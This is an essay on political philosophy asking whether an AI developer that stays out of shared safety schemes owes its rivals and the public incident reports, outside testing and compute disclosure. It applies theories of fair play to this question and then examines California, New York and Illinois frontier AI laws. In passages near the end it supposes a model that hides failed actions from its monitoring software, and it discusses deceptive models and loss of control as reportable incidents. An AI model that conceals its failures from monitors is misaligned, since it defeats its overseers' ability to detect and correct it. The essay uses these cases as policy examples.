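Robert Nozick rejected the principle of fair play altogether. He imagined that your neighbours find a public-address system and use it to entertain the neighbourhood. Each of the 364 other adults has a day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. After 138 days, your turn comes. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, and laughed. Nozick thought it obvious that you needn't take your turn, since you may have known all along that a year of other people's broadcasts wasn't worth a day of your time.

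Nozick considered requiring that the benefits outweigh the costs for each person, but didn't think that was enough. You might gain only slightly from the broadcasts while your neighbours treasure them, and it would be odd if you owed as much as they do. You also shouldn't have to "imagine dirt" as you cross a street that others have swept, just to avoid being accused of free riding. A group that throws books into people's houses can't then demand payment for them. He concluded that nobody has to contribute to such schemes without consenting.

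Most defenders of fair play agree with him that you don't have to give up your day. They say their principle never required it, but they disagree about why.

### Accepting a benefit and merely receiving one

Simmons answers that the principle applies to people who accept a benefit, and you have only received one. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and more intelligent, the man has benefited but hasn't accepted anything.

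Accepting a benefit is also different from consenting to the scheme that provides it. Simmons imagines a neighbourhood whose tap water has turned yellow. The residents vote to dig a well, and Jones announces angrily that he'll have nothing to do with it. The others dig and pay for the well, and Jones then takes water home from it every night. He clearly owes his share because he accepted the water, even though he never consented to the scheme.

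On Simmons's account, people accept a benefit if they try to get it and succeed, or if they take it willingly and knowingly. Acceptance is easy to establish for well water, which he calls "readily available" because anyone can avoid it without inconvenience. It is much harder to establish for "open" benefits such as clean streets or the protection of an army, which people can't avoid without changing how they live. To accept an open benefit, people must know that it comes from a cooperative scheme, not regard it as forced on them, and think it worth the burdens that come with it.

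Willie, another of Simmons's characters, likes a tidy neighbourhood as much as anyone but would rather live in an ugly one than spend his weekends gardening. His neighbours call him a free rider. Simmons disagrees and compares Willie to a salesman who works in the same streets all week and enjoys them just as much, but whom nobody would ask to do yard work. Simmons accepts that, on this view, hardly any citizens have a duty of fair play to obey the law.

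### Benefits that nobody can turn down

Arneson thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the farmers in the valley accepted their protection, because the sentries protect all of them whether they choose it or not. A farmer who oddly believes that safety is worth nothing to him may not deserve blame for refusing to stand guard, but he still acts wrongly, just as someone who takes another person's car acts wrongly whatever his motives.

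Arneson limits the principle to goods that members can't withhold from non-members, so that people who throw books at others can't demand payment for them. If the members could have negotiated a price first and didn't, the good is a gift. His earlier version from 1982, which Cullity quotes, also requires the good to be worth its cost to each recipient. That requirement would release Nozick's reluctant listener from any obligation to contribute.

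Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, thinks Nozick's examples are persuasive mainly because broadcasts and free books don't matter much. He calls goods that people can do without "discretionary". Presumptive goods are so necessary to an acceptable life that everyone may be presumed to want them, and physical security is the plainest example. Suppose the rulers of neighbouring territories announce that they will massacre the people of a small country, and its inhabitants organise compulsory military service. Klosko thinks a man who would rather go about his business is obliged to serve, even though others set up the scheme without his asking. He thinks people are likewise obliged to comply with water rationing in a drought that threatens everyone's livelihood.

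Klosko also requires that burdens be divided fairly and that the benefits obviously outweigh them. He weighs benefits against burdens for the community as a whole, so a person may owe a share even if they don't benefit on balance. But nobody has to join a defence that is almost certain to fail. The commander at the Alamo in 1836 let people leave if they wanted to, and Klosko remarks that "Hopeless causes require volunteers." For much the same reason, developers wouldn't have to join a safety scheme whose tests couldn't detect the dangers they were meant to find.

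Cullity extends the principle to unsolicited benefits that are not vital and could be withheld. In one example, every fisherman but one agrees to stop polluting a lake and to help pay for cleaning it. The holdout protests that he never chose to receive this benefit, and that the others can find another lake if they don't want him to have it. His pollution alone may be too little to affect the fish. Cullity still thinks the holdout is being unfair, and tries to convince people who disagree.

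Cullity starts from a passenger who rides without paying where the bus system relies on honesty, which most people agree is unfair. He argues that it's unfair because she depends on other people's willingness to pay but won't pay herself. He calls this an "objectionably preferential" way to treat oneself, and the fisherman does it too. A follower of Simmons would say that it's unfair because she chose to take the ride, but passengers who pay choose to take it too. The fault can't lie in planning to ride for free either, since she might have boarded meaning to pay and changed her mind when no conductor came.

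A follower of Simmons can still reply that people who can refuse a benefit have some control over what they owe. The passenger could have walked, but the fisherman couldn't stop the others from cleaning the lake. This difference matters, though perhaps less than it first seems, because the fisherman chose to make his living from a lake that other people also depend on.

Cullity thinks people may refuse to pay for some benefits they didn't ask for. If elves mend a man's shoes overnight and send him a bill, he needn't pay it, even if the work is good value, because nearly everyone would be worse off if people had to pay for whatever others chose to do for them. So Cullity asks whether practically everyone would lose if all comparable demands were binding. He also requires that the person gain on balance from the scheme, and he excuses anyone whose refusal raises a legitimate moral objection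 to it.

### What the careful holdout gains

The careful developer that refuses to join is like the fisherman, except that it already takes its own precautions. It benefits from what other companies learned from their incidents, and from test methods that evaluators improved by working on those companies' models. If the scheme prevents accidents, the developer also benefits from the public's trust in AI companies and from a lower risk that a disaster at a rival leads a government to suspend every frontier model.

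Assuming that the scheme is just and worth its cost to the company, what the company owes depends on which account of fair play is right:

| Benefit | Simmons | Arneson | Klosko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons from others' incidents | Owes a share, because its staff seek them out | Owes a share only if members can't withhold them | Owes a share, because its staff seek them out |
| Better test methods | Owes a share if its staff use them | Owes a share only if members can't withhold them | Owes a share if its staff use them |
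| Public trust | Owes a share only if it takes the benefit willingly and thinks it worth the price | Owes a share | Owes nothing for this alone |
| Fewer industry-wide shutdowns | Owes a share only if it takes the benefit willingly and thinks it worth the price | Owes a share | Owes nothing for this alone |

The case that the company owes something is clearest for the incident summaries, because its safety team chooses to read them. In this respect the company resembles Jones at the well. It could object that the well was for members, whereas the other developers published their summaries for anyone to read, and reading a publication doesn't oblige anyone to contribute to it. This objection is good if the developers publish to show how responsible they are, but weaker if they publish on the understanding that others in the business will do the same and the company knows this.

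On Arneson's account, it matters whether the members could have kept the summaries to themselves. Withholding an urgent warning could end in disaster for third parties. Klosko treats a good as nonexcludable when keeping people out would be prohibitively expensive or inconvenient, and a disaster seems to meet that test. So members can't reasonably withhold urgent warnings. They could withhold routine lessons and test methods, and if they give these away, Arneson would probably call them gifts.

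The company can avoid benefiting from public trust and a lower risk of a shutdown only by leaving the business. If it sincerely thinks joining is too great a burden, it is in Willie's position. Klosko would presumably call both benefits discretionary, because people can live acceptable lives without them, even though profits may depend on them. Protection from a pandemic is as clear a presumptive good as an army, but it goes to human beings rather than to companies, which can't fall ill. The company's founders and engineers do gain from it, along with everyone else.

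The company may also deny that it gains on balance. In the earlier example, a developer with excellent tests of its own got $2 million a year out of a full scheme and put in $3 million. Those figures left out shutdowns. Suppose a month-long suspension of all frontier models would cost the company $500 million, and the others' participation cuts the yearly chance of one by a percentage point. That adds $5 million a year to its benefits, for a net gain of $4 million. If joining also brought a 1 per cent yearly chance of a leak that cost it $500 million, it would again lose $1 million a year. Cullity would count the leaks, because he includes costs for which the members of a scheme are morally answerable, as in his example of a clean-up that leaves lake water unsafe to drink.

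Nobody knows the real figures, and the company has an interest in exaggerating its costs. Arneson and Cullity both think that people can be wrong about what a benefit is worth to them, so neither would treat the company's own opinion as decisive. But both would let the company stay out if the scheme really does leave it worse off. Klosko might not, at least where the scheme provides a presumptive good.

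The fear of leaks might also be a legitimate moral objection, if a stolen incident log would help criminals attack the public. But Cullity excuses a refusal only if it actually expresses such an objection. Gangsters who free ride on their own extortion racket can treat one another unfairly, even though the racket is wrong. Similarly, a company that stays out to save money can't excuse itself by citing other people's worries about security.

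### Whether there is a scheme to free ride on

A duty of fair play also depends on other people carrying burdens. If no developer shares anything, none of them is free riding on the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free riding raises the possibility of people bringing about a catastrophe in this way without anyone doing anything wrong. That would hold only if nobody outside the group had a complaint, and in the case of AI, people outside the group do.

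At the end of 2026, EU and Californian laws already require developers to report serious incidents, but much of their outside testing is still voluntary. A developer that refuses to join would therefore owe more for incident reports than for shared test results. How much it owes also depends partly on whether officials share the lessons from those reports, since other developers can't learn from them otherwise.

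Simmons would also question whether the companies are cooperating. He thinks a cooperative scheme requires a common purpose that the participants are conscious of, and a company that files reports only to avoid a fine may not have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) describes a similar objection from Patrick Durning. He argued that if people would get the same benefits whether others cooperated or merely complied, there is no reason to credit those benefits to cooperation. Arneson agrees that the intention to cooperate matters, but suggests that a latent intention may be enough, meaning one that people would form if they understood what they were doing together. Safety staff who hope their reports will help their counterparts at other companies would easily meet that standard.

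In 2023 the philosopher Tim Juvshik argued that free riding justifies regulating AI. Neither the EU's law nor California's existed then, and this kind of argument supports continuing a scheme better than starting one. Before a law takes effect, most developers share little, so a holdout owes them little, and unfairness to them can hardly be the reason for passing the law. Once the others have been reporting for a year or two and the holdout has learned from them, it owes them a debt that the state could enforce. A legislature therefore needs a different reason to begin, such as preventing harm or assuring developers that their rivals will take part.

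### To whom the holdout owes its share

A free rider owes its share to the people whose efforts it has benefited from, here mostly other developers, and they can release it from that obligation. Suppose the other four would rather not receive the holdout's incident reports, perhaps because they don't want to be liable for ignoring them. If they release the holdout, it owes nothing more as far as fair play goes, but a hospital whose network its model might break into still has just as much reason to want those reports.

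The size of the debt doesn't match the danger either, because it grows with what a company has gained from the others. A careful developer that reads every summary owes a good deal, while a reckless newcomer that reads none owes much less, even though anyone worried about accidents would want to hear from the newcomer first. A sole frontier developer would have no fellow participants and so no debt, however dangerous its models were.

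One way around this is to count the public as a participant. Taxpayers fund government evaluators, hospitals and banks patch their systems when someone finds a new method of attack, and everyone lives with the risk that remains. Klosko doesn't require participants to bear equal burdens. Some soldiers, for example, have much more pleasant duties than others. So perhaps the public does its share by paying the evaluators, and a developer does its share by opening its records.

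This works for taxpayers, and possibly for the hospitals. But Hart gave the right to people who have restricted their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise. Living with a danger isn't a contribution of that kind, just as living beside a railway isn't helping to run it. Those who contribute least, such as children or villagers in a country without any AI law, may also have the most to lose, so it would be strange to make their complaint depend on having contributed.

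The scheme could instead be the whole legal order. Simmons denied that ordinary citizens have accepted its benefits, because they are born into it and can avoid most of them only by emigrating. A company can't say this as easily, because its founders asked the state to incorporate it and it will ask the police and courts for help if someone steals its model weights. Simmons counts police protection as a readily available benefit when a person has to request it. So a company may well owe something to its fellow taxpayers even if most individuals don't, although it could reply that it bought these services with its taxes.

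If the fair play argument works, it gives a developer a reason to obey any reasonably just law, such as a parking law. It doesn't explain why legislators should require incident reports in particular, and it gives little support for duties to people abroad.

### From owing a share to being made to pay

Philosophers have often passed quickly over the step from an obligation to its enforcement. Klosko simply assumes that if people have obligations to cooperate, some coercion is justified. Arneson thinks every moral obligation may in principle be enforced, as long as the penalty is proportionate to the stakes and to the offender's culpability. This seems too quick, since hardly anyone wants the police to make adults keep in touch with their parents. Arneson could answer that any penalty in that case would be disproportionate, but he would still need to explain what makes a penalty proportionate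 for a developer.

Cullity is more cautious. He thinks the fisherman is being unfair but denies that the other fishermen may force him to pay. He argues that if they were allowed to enforce their own complaints, fairness would require letting everyone else do the same, and nearly everyone would be worse off than if they left enforcement to the police. Other developers therefore may not seize the holdout's incident log, though they may criticise the holdout and stop sending it routine lessons.

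Cullity allows coercion that is part of the scheme itself, if the scheme still meets his conditions once the burden of being coerced is counted. For ordinary citizens, that burden includes some loss of autonomy, which he admits is hard to weigh against public benefits. For a company, it is mostly a loss of money and secrecy. A legal duty to report, enforced by a regulator, could therefore meet his conditions more easily than a general duty to obey the state.

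A developer that refuses to join might object that it is paternalistic to make it contribute in return for benefits it never asked for. The American philosopher Christopher Wellman has raised this objection against fair play in general. Arneson replies that the coercion is for the sake of those who contribute, so the argument for it applies even if the free rider has judged its own interests very well.

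Fair play can justify only proportionate penalties. If a developer saves $3 million a year by staying out, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is roughly the right order of magnitude. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. What the company owes its competitors can't justify a penalty that large, so the justification would have to be the danger to third parties.

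### The natural duty of justice

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls gave up fair play as the basis of citizens' general duty to obey the law. He relied instead on a natural duty of justice, which requires people to support and comply with "just institutions that exist and apply to us". People have natural duties because they are moral agents, whether or not they have agreed to anything or received any benefit, and they owe these duties to everyone. So a villager who has contributed nothing and given the developer no benefit has as good a claim on the developer as its competitors do.

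According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on political obligation, Simmons suspects that Klosko's theory is a natural duty theory in disguise. This suspicion has some force, because if a good is so vital that people must help supply it whether or not they asked for it, others' earlier contributions may do little to explain the obligation.

Later philosophers have based the duty on different grounds. Wellman appeals to the duty to rescue people in peril when doing so is easy, and Anna Stilz to respect for other people's freedom. They and others argue for acting through law because people disagree in good faith about what justice requires. The holdout believes that its own tests protect the public better than the official ones, and its rivals may believe the same about theirs. If each acts on its own judgement, the public has to live with decisions it had no say in. Many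 of these philosophers therefore require the rules to come from a democratic procedure or to respect certain individual rights.

The usual objection is that such a general duty can't explain why anyone should support one country's institutions over another's. A company in San Francisco might think that the EU's rules protect more people than California's, and ask why it can't follow only those. Some defenders reply that people who live close together affect one another more often and more intensely, so they most need common rules. This reply is less convincing for a developer with users on every continent. But such a company can usually comply with several sets of rules at once. The burden of doing so is a reason for governments to make their rules compatible, not for the company to follow only one set.

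It is also doubtful whether a company can have natural duties, since it may not be a moral agent. But its directors are moral agents, and they decide whether the company reports incidents.

Unlike fair play, the natural duty can apply before any other developer has contributed. Rawls thought that people should also help to bring about just arrangements that don't yet exist, provided the burden on them isn't too great. Filing an incident report would probably be a small enough burden, but handing over a model's weights might not be.

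## Whether developers may contribute in their own way, and who sets the rules

The careful holdout can accept that it owes other developers something and argue that it has already contributed. Suppose it spends $5 million a year on safety research that it publishes for anyone to use, and tests every model with its own staff. Joining the shared scheme would cost it only $3 million a year, the figure used earlier. It might ask why its competitors should benefit from its research and also decide what else it must do for them.

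The tests add little to this argument, because the scheme's members also test their own models and then do more. The research supports it better. The members may publish research too, and a company that publishes mainly to attract good engineers gives up less than its budget suggests, but $5 million worth of useful work is still hard to dismiss as free riding.

### The runner who bakes cakes

The holdout is claiming a discretionary response, meaning that someone who owes a fair return may choose its form. The philosopher Jiafeng Zhu made this claim in 2015 to argue against using fair play to justify a duty to obey the law. In his example, John runs on paths that his neighbours clean together every Saturday. He refuses to join them, but every week he leaves home-baked cakes for them at the community centre, which they enjoy very much. John doesn't seem to be taking advantage of anyone. Zhu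 concludes that fair play may oblige people to give something back, but can't by itself oblige them to do it by following the rules.

Brown (2023) begins with Miguel, who jogs at night in a park that a neighbourhood watch keeps safe but never takes a turn on patrol. The watch has thousands of volunteers, so he hardly adds to anybody's burden, yet something about his behaviour seems wrong. Brown thinks that people like Miguel owe something in return but have some choice about what they give. According to Klosko's (2025) account of her view in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, national defence depends on scientists and factory workers as well as soldiers, so a citizen could repay what she receives by helping in a way that no law demands. Brown adds that the citizen may do this only if she is confident that enough other people are following the rules to keep the country safe.

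AI safety is a bit like defence in this respect, since it depends on research and network security as well as incident reports. If four developers report their incidents and a fifth supplies research that all of them need, then on Brown's view the fifth has a serious case for being allowed to contribute in that way.

### Klosko's reply

George Klosko accepts that John's cakes may be enough. He is less sure about Dolores, whose neighbours take turns driving their children to school. She dislikes driving, so she writes a poem in their honour instead. Her neighbours may disagree about whether the poem is a fair substitute for a year of driving, and Dolores probably remembers how hard it was to write. Klosko cites psychological research finding that people overrate their own performance and tend to judge moral questions in their own favour, so even someone who means to contribute fairly may contribute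 too little.

The holdout's safety team will similarly think well of its own papers. But the other developers would like to see a competitor's incident log, so they have a motive to call the papers worthless. Klosko admits that bias affects both sides.

If the members of a scheme can withhold its benefit, they can bargain with people who want to contribute in their own way. A guest who would rather play the cello at a potluck supper than bring a dish can ask the organisers, and stay at home if they say no. John can run somewhere else if his neighbours won't accept cakes as his contribution. When nobody can withhold the benefit, Klosko still lets people judge for themselves what to contribute, as long as they could live without the benefit. He doubts that a public radio station can require its listeners to pay $10 a month, even if it would close if everyone gave less.

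Klosko takes a different view of presumptive goods such as defence. Alicia is 18 and has to do two years of military service, but would rather make documentaries about the army. Making films may be a lighter burden than serving, and if she may choose, so may everyone else, which could leave the country without an army. On Brown's view, she could answer that the army already has enough soldiers. Klosko replies that if the country needs only half of its young people, being excused is itself a benefit, and a lottery should decide who gets it. Similarly, if a safety scheme needs only three of five developers to work, it doesn't follow that the first two to ask to write papers instead should be excused.

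Some goods also need central direction. American factories made about three million cars in 1941 and only 139 more during the rest of the war, because a government board had switched them to making weapons. Klosko can't imagine this happening if each manufacturer had chosen its own way to help. A scheme among a handful of AI developers needs far less direction than a war economy, so this part of his argument applies only weakly. But the developers need to report the same kinds of event in the same terms, or nobody can compare their reports.

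When both sides may be biased, Klosko would settle whose opinion prevails by a vote. His reason is that a democratic procedure treats people as equals when they disagree and need a common rule. He doesn't claim that the majority is more likely to be right. He calls accepting the result an "epistemic sacrifice", since the holdout may still believe that its own tests are better but has to take the official ones.

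Klosko's usual conditions for fair play still apply, and the procedure for setting the rules must be reasonably fair. His argument is strong for the parts of the shared scheme that protect people from a catastrophe, but weak for any part that only saves developers money on their own research.

### Rules as the terms of an agreement

*Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* (Tosi 2018) gives a reason to follow the rules even if everyone judged their own contributions perfectly. Tosi thinks fair play works much like consent. A builder who has agreed to put up a garden wall can't dig a pond of equal value instead, because the agreement fixes what he has to do. Similarly, the rules of a cooperative scheme fix what someone who accepts its benefits has to do.

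Tosi relies on a remark by Rawls that what people produce together belongs to none of them until they have some understanding about how to share it. The rules are the members' offer to anyone who wants a share. Someone who takes a share and contributes whatever she thinks fair has ignored the offer and imposed her own terms. Tosi rejects a simpler argument, that the members have given up the freedom to choose how they contribute, so someone who keeps that freedom gets something extra. That person could make up for this by contributing a bit more, and the holdout may be doing so, since it spends $5 million where the members spend $3 million.

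This account supports the holdout on one point. Tosi thinks that even Jones, who takes water from the well in Simmons's example, doesn't violate fair play if his neighbours have no rule for letting newcomers join. He may owe them for the water, but that is a matter of property. On this view, the holdout is right that reading summaries that others posted without terms creates no duty to report. A law or an industry agreement would supply those terms.

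The comparison with consent can also seem strained, because the holdout has openly refused the terms. But Tosi, like Simmons on open benefits, treats acceptance as a state of mind, so the company can accept the lessons while rejecting the terms. He would excuse the company from joining if it would lose overall by doing so.

Tosi is stricter about rules that seem pointless. The philosopher Michael Huemer imagined a leaking lifeboat whose passengers choose Bob to make a plan. Bob tells them to bail out the water, pray to Poseidon, whip themselves with belts, and pay $50 each to Sally, who helped him get elected. Huemer thinks a passenger who only bails treats nobody unfairly. Tosi answers that people who disagree about what works often need to rely on one another to follow rules some of them think useless, or they would never bail out the boat. A developer should therefore fill in a section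 of the incident form it considers a waste of time, provided the scheme as a whole works. The $50 for Sally looks harder to defend, because Tosi also requires the rules to be reasonably just.

### Treating a developer as if it owed something

A regulator usually can't tell whether a holdout has sincerely decided that it owes nothing more or has talked itself into it. Renzo (2013), in *Fairness, self-deception and political obligation*, discusses a similar case, in which a government puts the antidote to a deadly virus in people's water and charges a tax for it. Anna knows she will get the antidote whether or not she pays. She wants to avoid the tax, so she dwells on her strong immune system until she honestly believes she doesn't need the antidote, and she declines it. Renzo thinks she still owes the tax if she would have wanted the antidote without that motive.

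Nobody can check what Anna would have wanted, so Renzo distinguishes between having a duty of fair play and being someone whom others may treat as having one. If a good is necessary for a decent life, the state may assume that Anna wants it and make her contribute, unless she gives plausible reasons for rejecting it. As a result, some people who have no duty of fair play will have to contribute.

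Renzo was writing about people who reject a benefit, but his distinction seems to apply equally well to people who say they have already given something in return for one. The holdout's research may be a fair return, but a regulator that can't confirm this could still treat the company as owing its incident reports until the company shows that it is. To do so, the company would have to let somebody compare its contribution with the other developers', which would mean opening some of the records it wants to keep closed.

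This reverses the presumption of liberty, and Renzo allows that reversal only for goods people can't do without. Since the regulator knows it may be holding a company to an obligation it doesn't have, it should at least offer a quick and inexpensive way to apply for an exemption.

### What research can and can't replace

Whether a developer may substitute another contribution for shared safety testing, incident reporting or compute disclosure depends a good deal on whether someone else could do its part. John may bring cakes instead of sweeping the path partly because a neighbour can sweep his stretch just as well.

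No one else can supply a holdout's incident reports, because only the holdout knows what is in its log. Suppose that once a year each of five developers catches a model hiding a failed action, and each takes it for a fluke. An official who received all five reports would see a pattern. If one developer sent a research paper on another subject instead, the official would still have four reports and might notice the pattern. If all five did so, the official would have none. A paper that described the failure in detail would be an adequate substitute, but only because it would effectively be an incident report.

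Testing leaves more room for choice. The holdout could reasonably ask to use its own methods if outside evaluators agree that those methods find at least as much as the standard ones, and it could lend the evaluators staff or computing power instead of paying a fee. It can't replace the outside evaluators, because their purpose is to spare other people from having to take the company's word. Some tests also have to be the same for every developer, or officials can't tell which of two models is more dangerous.

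No other contribution can substitute for compute disclosure. An authority that wants a list of the largest training runs can't use one with unknown gaps, and it can't find those gaps by reading a safety paper. Reporting the figure takes very little work, so a company that offers $5 million worth of research instead is presumably worried about secrecy rather than an unfair share of the work.

However, a contribution isn't owed just because it would be useful. If a man owes his neighbour $20, the neighbour can't demand his diary instead, even if he would find it more interesting. The developers in the scheme escape this objection only because they hand over their own logs and ask for the same in return. If they keep back the embarrassing parts, they can't demand those parts from the holdout. Third parties don't need to have handed over anything, because their argument rests on preventing harm.

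### Clara and the firehouse

Klosko imagines that Clara's neighbours spend a weekend trimming the trees on their street and then tell her to paint the firehouse red. She likes the trees, and they benefit her more than the painting would burden her. She may owe her neighbours something in return, but their demand can still be unfair, because they chose work that suited them and assigned hers without asking her. Klosko adds that people who set the terms alone will probably favour themselves.

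The holdout could say the same about the companies that helped shape the rules it must follow. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's SB 315 before the legislature passed it. Both also testified for it, and according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to create a "de facto" national standard. Anthropic went further in October, when it confirmed that it was circulating its draft federal bill (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*).

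On the favourable reading, these companies asked for burdens they would bear themselves. The revenue threshold for the Illinois audits exempts most small rivals. Others also shaped the bill through late amendments, which clarified who may act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect trade secrets, and addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a safety nonprofit and the state's emergency agency, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The technology trade group TechNet argued against the audit requirement in committee and lost. The bill then passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, while Clara never got a hearing or a vote.

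On the unfavourable reading, the companies supported a law that costs them little and their competitors a lot. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, said the bill turned practices that the leading labs already follow voluntarily into a standard for every leading developer, according to Infobae's *Illinois aprueba una ley pionera sobre seguridad para regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026). If complying costs one of these labs an extra $1 million and a rival starting from nothing $10 million, the lab gains an advantage over its rival while looking public-spirited.

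Jeremy Kudon, the head of a start-up coalition, made a complaint of this kind when he called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few lawyers or none. The complaint doesn't fit the threshold well, because a company with half a billion dollars in revenue can afford a lawyer. It would be stronger if legislators lowered the threshold or if big customers began to demand audits from their smaller suppliers. As the law stands, it most burdens large developers that have no safety programme. Rivals that already have one may support the audits partly for that reason, but the audits can still be a good idea.

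Anthropic's federal draft has drawn nearly the opposite criticism. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi accuses the company of protecting itself from enforcement, since the draft would override more state law than the FRONTIER Act and give the government weaker powers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the draft would replace state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and let labs pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Whether the company has changed its position depends on whether its draft would count as a strong law.

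A more sympathetic explanation is that Anthropic had reason to fear how officials might use a power to block models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that in June Washington forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by thezvi, thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act but "pretty reasonable". He says limiting emergency powers could make sense if you didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

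If the critics are right about the draft, the companies have let themselves off lightly, and the holdout could hardly complain about that. Third parties could, because they need the protection and had no part in writing the draft. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supported independent audits at the federal level. This is some evidence that large developers don't always want the lightest rules, but endorsements are a poor guide to motives in either direction. It seems better to ask whether legislators would have good reason to pass the rule even if no company supported it, and whether those who must obey it or depend on it could influence what it contains.

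On the second point, Klosko's appeal to democracy supports state laws less well than federal ones. A company has no vote, and its founders in San Francisco can't vote in Illinois. They can testify there, and Illinois can also argue that nobody has to offer a model to its residents, much as John can run somewhere else. But withdrawing from one state after another would soon become very expensive.

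Much may also remain undecided after the vote. Illinois requires developers to explain how they apply industry standards, and TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards exist yet. If staff from the three or four biggest labs write those standards among themselves, Clara's problem returns. Smaller developers, the holdout and people who speak for the public should therefore have a part in writing them before a regulator enforces them.

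### Sharing the cost fairly

Suppose an outside audit costs $2 million whatever the size of the company. That is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, 0.4 per cent for one that earns $500 million, and 20 per cent for a start-up that earns $10 million. A flat charge would therefore burden companies very unequally, and a revenue threshold is a simple way to protect the start-up.

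A revenue threshold alone can miss a rich newcomer that has not yet sold anything. The policy framework on which Anthropic based its draft would also cover a developer of very large models that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts. Either kind of threshold makes costs jump, since a company that grows from $499 million in revenue to $501 million would face a $2 million bill. Legislators could avoid this by funding audits through a levy of, say, 0.02 per cent of revenue above $500 million. A company that earned $600 million would pay $20,000, and one that earned $20 billion would pay $3.9 million. Companies would also no longer pay their auditors directly.

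A levy on revenue is only roughly fair. Fair play suggests that developers should pay in proportion to what they gain from the scheme, while concern for third parties suggests that they should pay in proportion to the danger they create. Officials can't measure gain or danger very well, but revenue tracks both to some extent, because a company with more customers usually has more to lose from an industry-wide shutdown and more people who could misuse its models. The careful holdout would pay more than the danger it creates warrants, and could reasonably ask for a discount once outside evaluators have confirmed that it is careful.

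Small developers should be exempt from audits and fees, but not from every duty to report. If a ten-person company's model breaks into a hospital's network, other developers need to hear about it just as much as if the company were large, and a short report might take one employee a day. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which is about bias rather than catastrophe, also favours more disclosure but says regulators should avoid overburdening companies with fewer resources.

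Open-weight developers, which publish a model's weights for anyone to download, perhaps have the best claim to have contributed in their own way. Once the weights are out, evaluators and competitors can study the model without asking permission. That replaces much of what outside testing would provide after release. It doesn't replace testing before release, which matters more for these models because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Published weights also don't reveal near misses in training.

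Other duties need some adjustment for open-weight developers. Such a developer often can't see what happens on other people's computers, so it should have to report only the incidents it learns of. It may also earn little from a model it gives away, so a revenue threshold would exempt it however dangerous the model was. If a university consortium or a charity trained an open-weight model using more than 10^26 operations, it would be fair for taxpayers to cover its testing costs, since the public would get both the model and the protection that testing provides.

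## Compelling developers to report incidents

Suppose again that the careful holdout finds and repairs a model that has been hiding failed actions from its monitoring software. The case for a reporting duty depends on whether it would help another developer whose model has the same fault. It would help only if the episode met the legal definition of an incident, the report reached an official in time, and the official passed the warning on.

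*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices that designers of an incident reporting system must make: which events count, what a report contains, who must or may submit one, and who receives the information. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report, and the state's legislature cited it when it passed California's frontier AI law three months later.

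### Where a report goes

California's incident report form requires very little information. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer can amend the report later. The form goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must review it. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office doesn't have to review their reports.

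The office or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain the reports under California's public records law. Each year, starting on 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

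Other developers aren't among the recipients. If the holdout reported its fault in February 2027, a rival with the same fault might learn of it from a summary the following January, probably in terms too general to help. New York and Illinois also direct reports to other public bodies, and their yearly summaries start in 2028 and 2029. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested letting agencies share anonymised findings with other companies that could benefit. An official might still call a rival's safety team, but a company that has to report its incidents for other people's benefit can fairly expect the law to provide for that warning. A legislature could fix this by requiring the office to alert affected developers within, say, a week.

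### Which events count

The definition of a "critical safety incident" is almost the same in California, New York and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version. The definition is narrower than the term suggests. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

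Only the category of deceptive models clearly covers near misses, and it applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The holdout's model deceived its developer, but if it was hiding a failed file transfer, the company's lawyers could honestly conclude that the deception didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The company would then keep the episode in its log and not report it.

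The rule on stolen weights is harder to defend because it requires a report only after somebody gets hurt. If a thief copied a dangerous model in March and first hurt somebody with it in October, the police would have lost seven months when they could have been looking for the thief.

Bommasani and colleagues would start with a tightly defined set of harms and have officials review and widen it. They point to other fields, where overly broad rules have buried useful reports under trivial ones. That seems sensible, but a narrow definition can still include events that injure nobody. Legislators could require a report whenever someone steals a frontier model's weights or a model gets into an outside network without permission. Both events should be rare and are fairly easy to recognise. The FRONTIER Act already counts a loss of control that hurts nobody.

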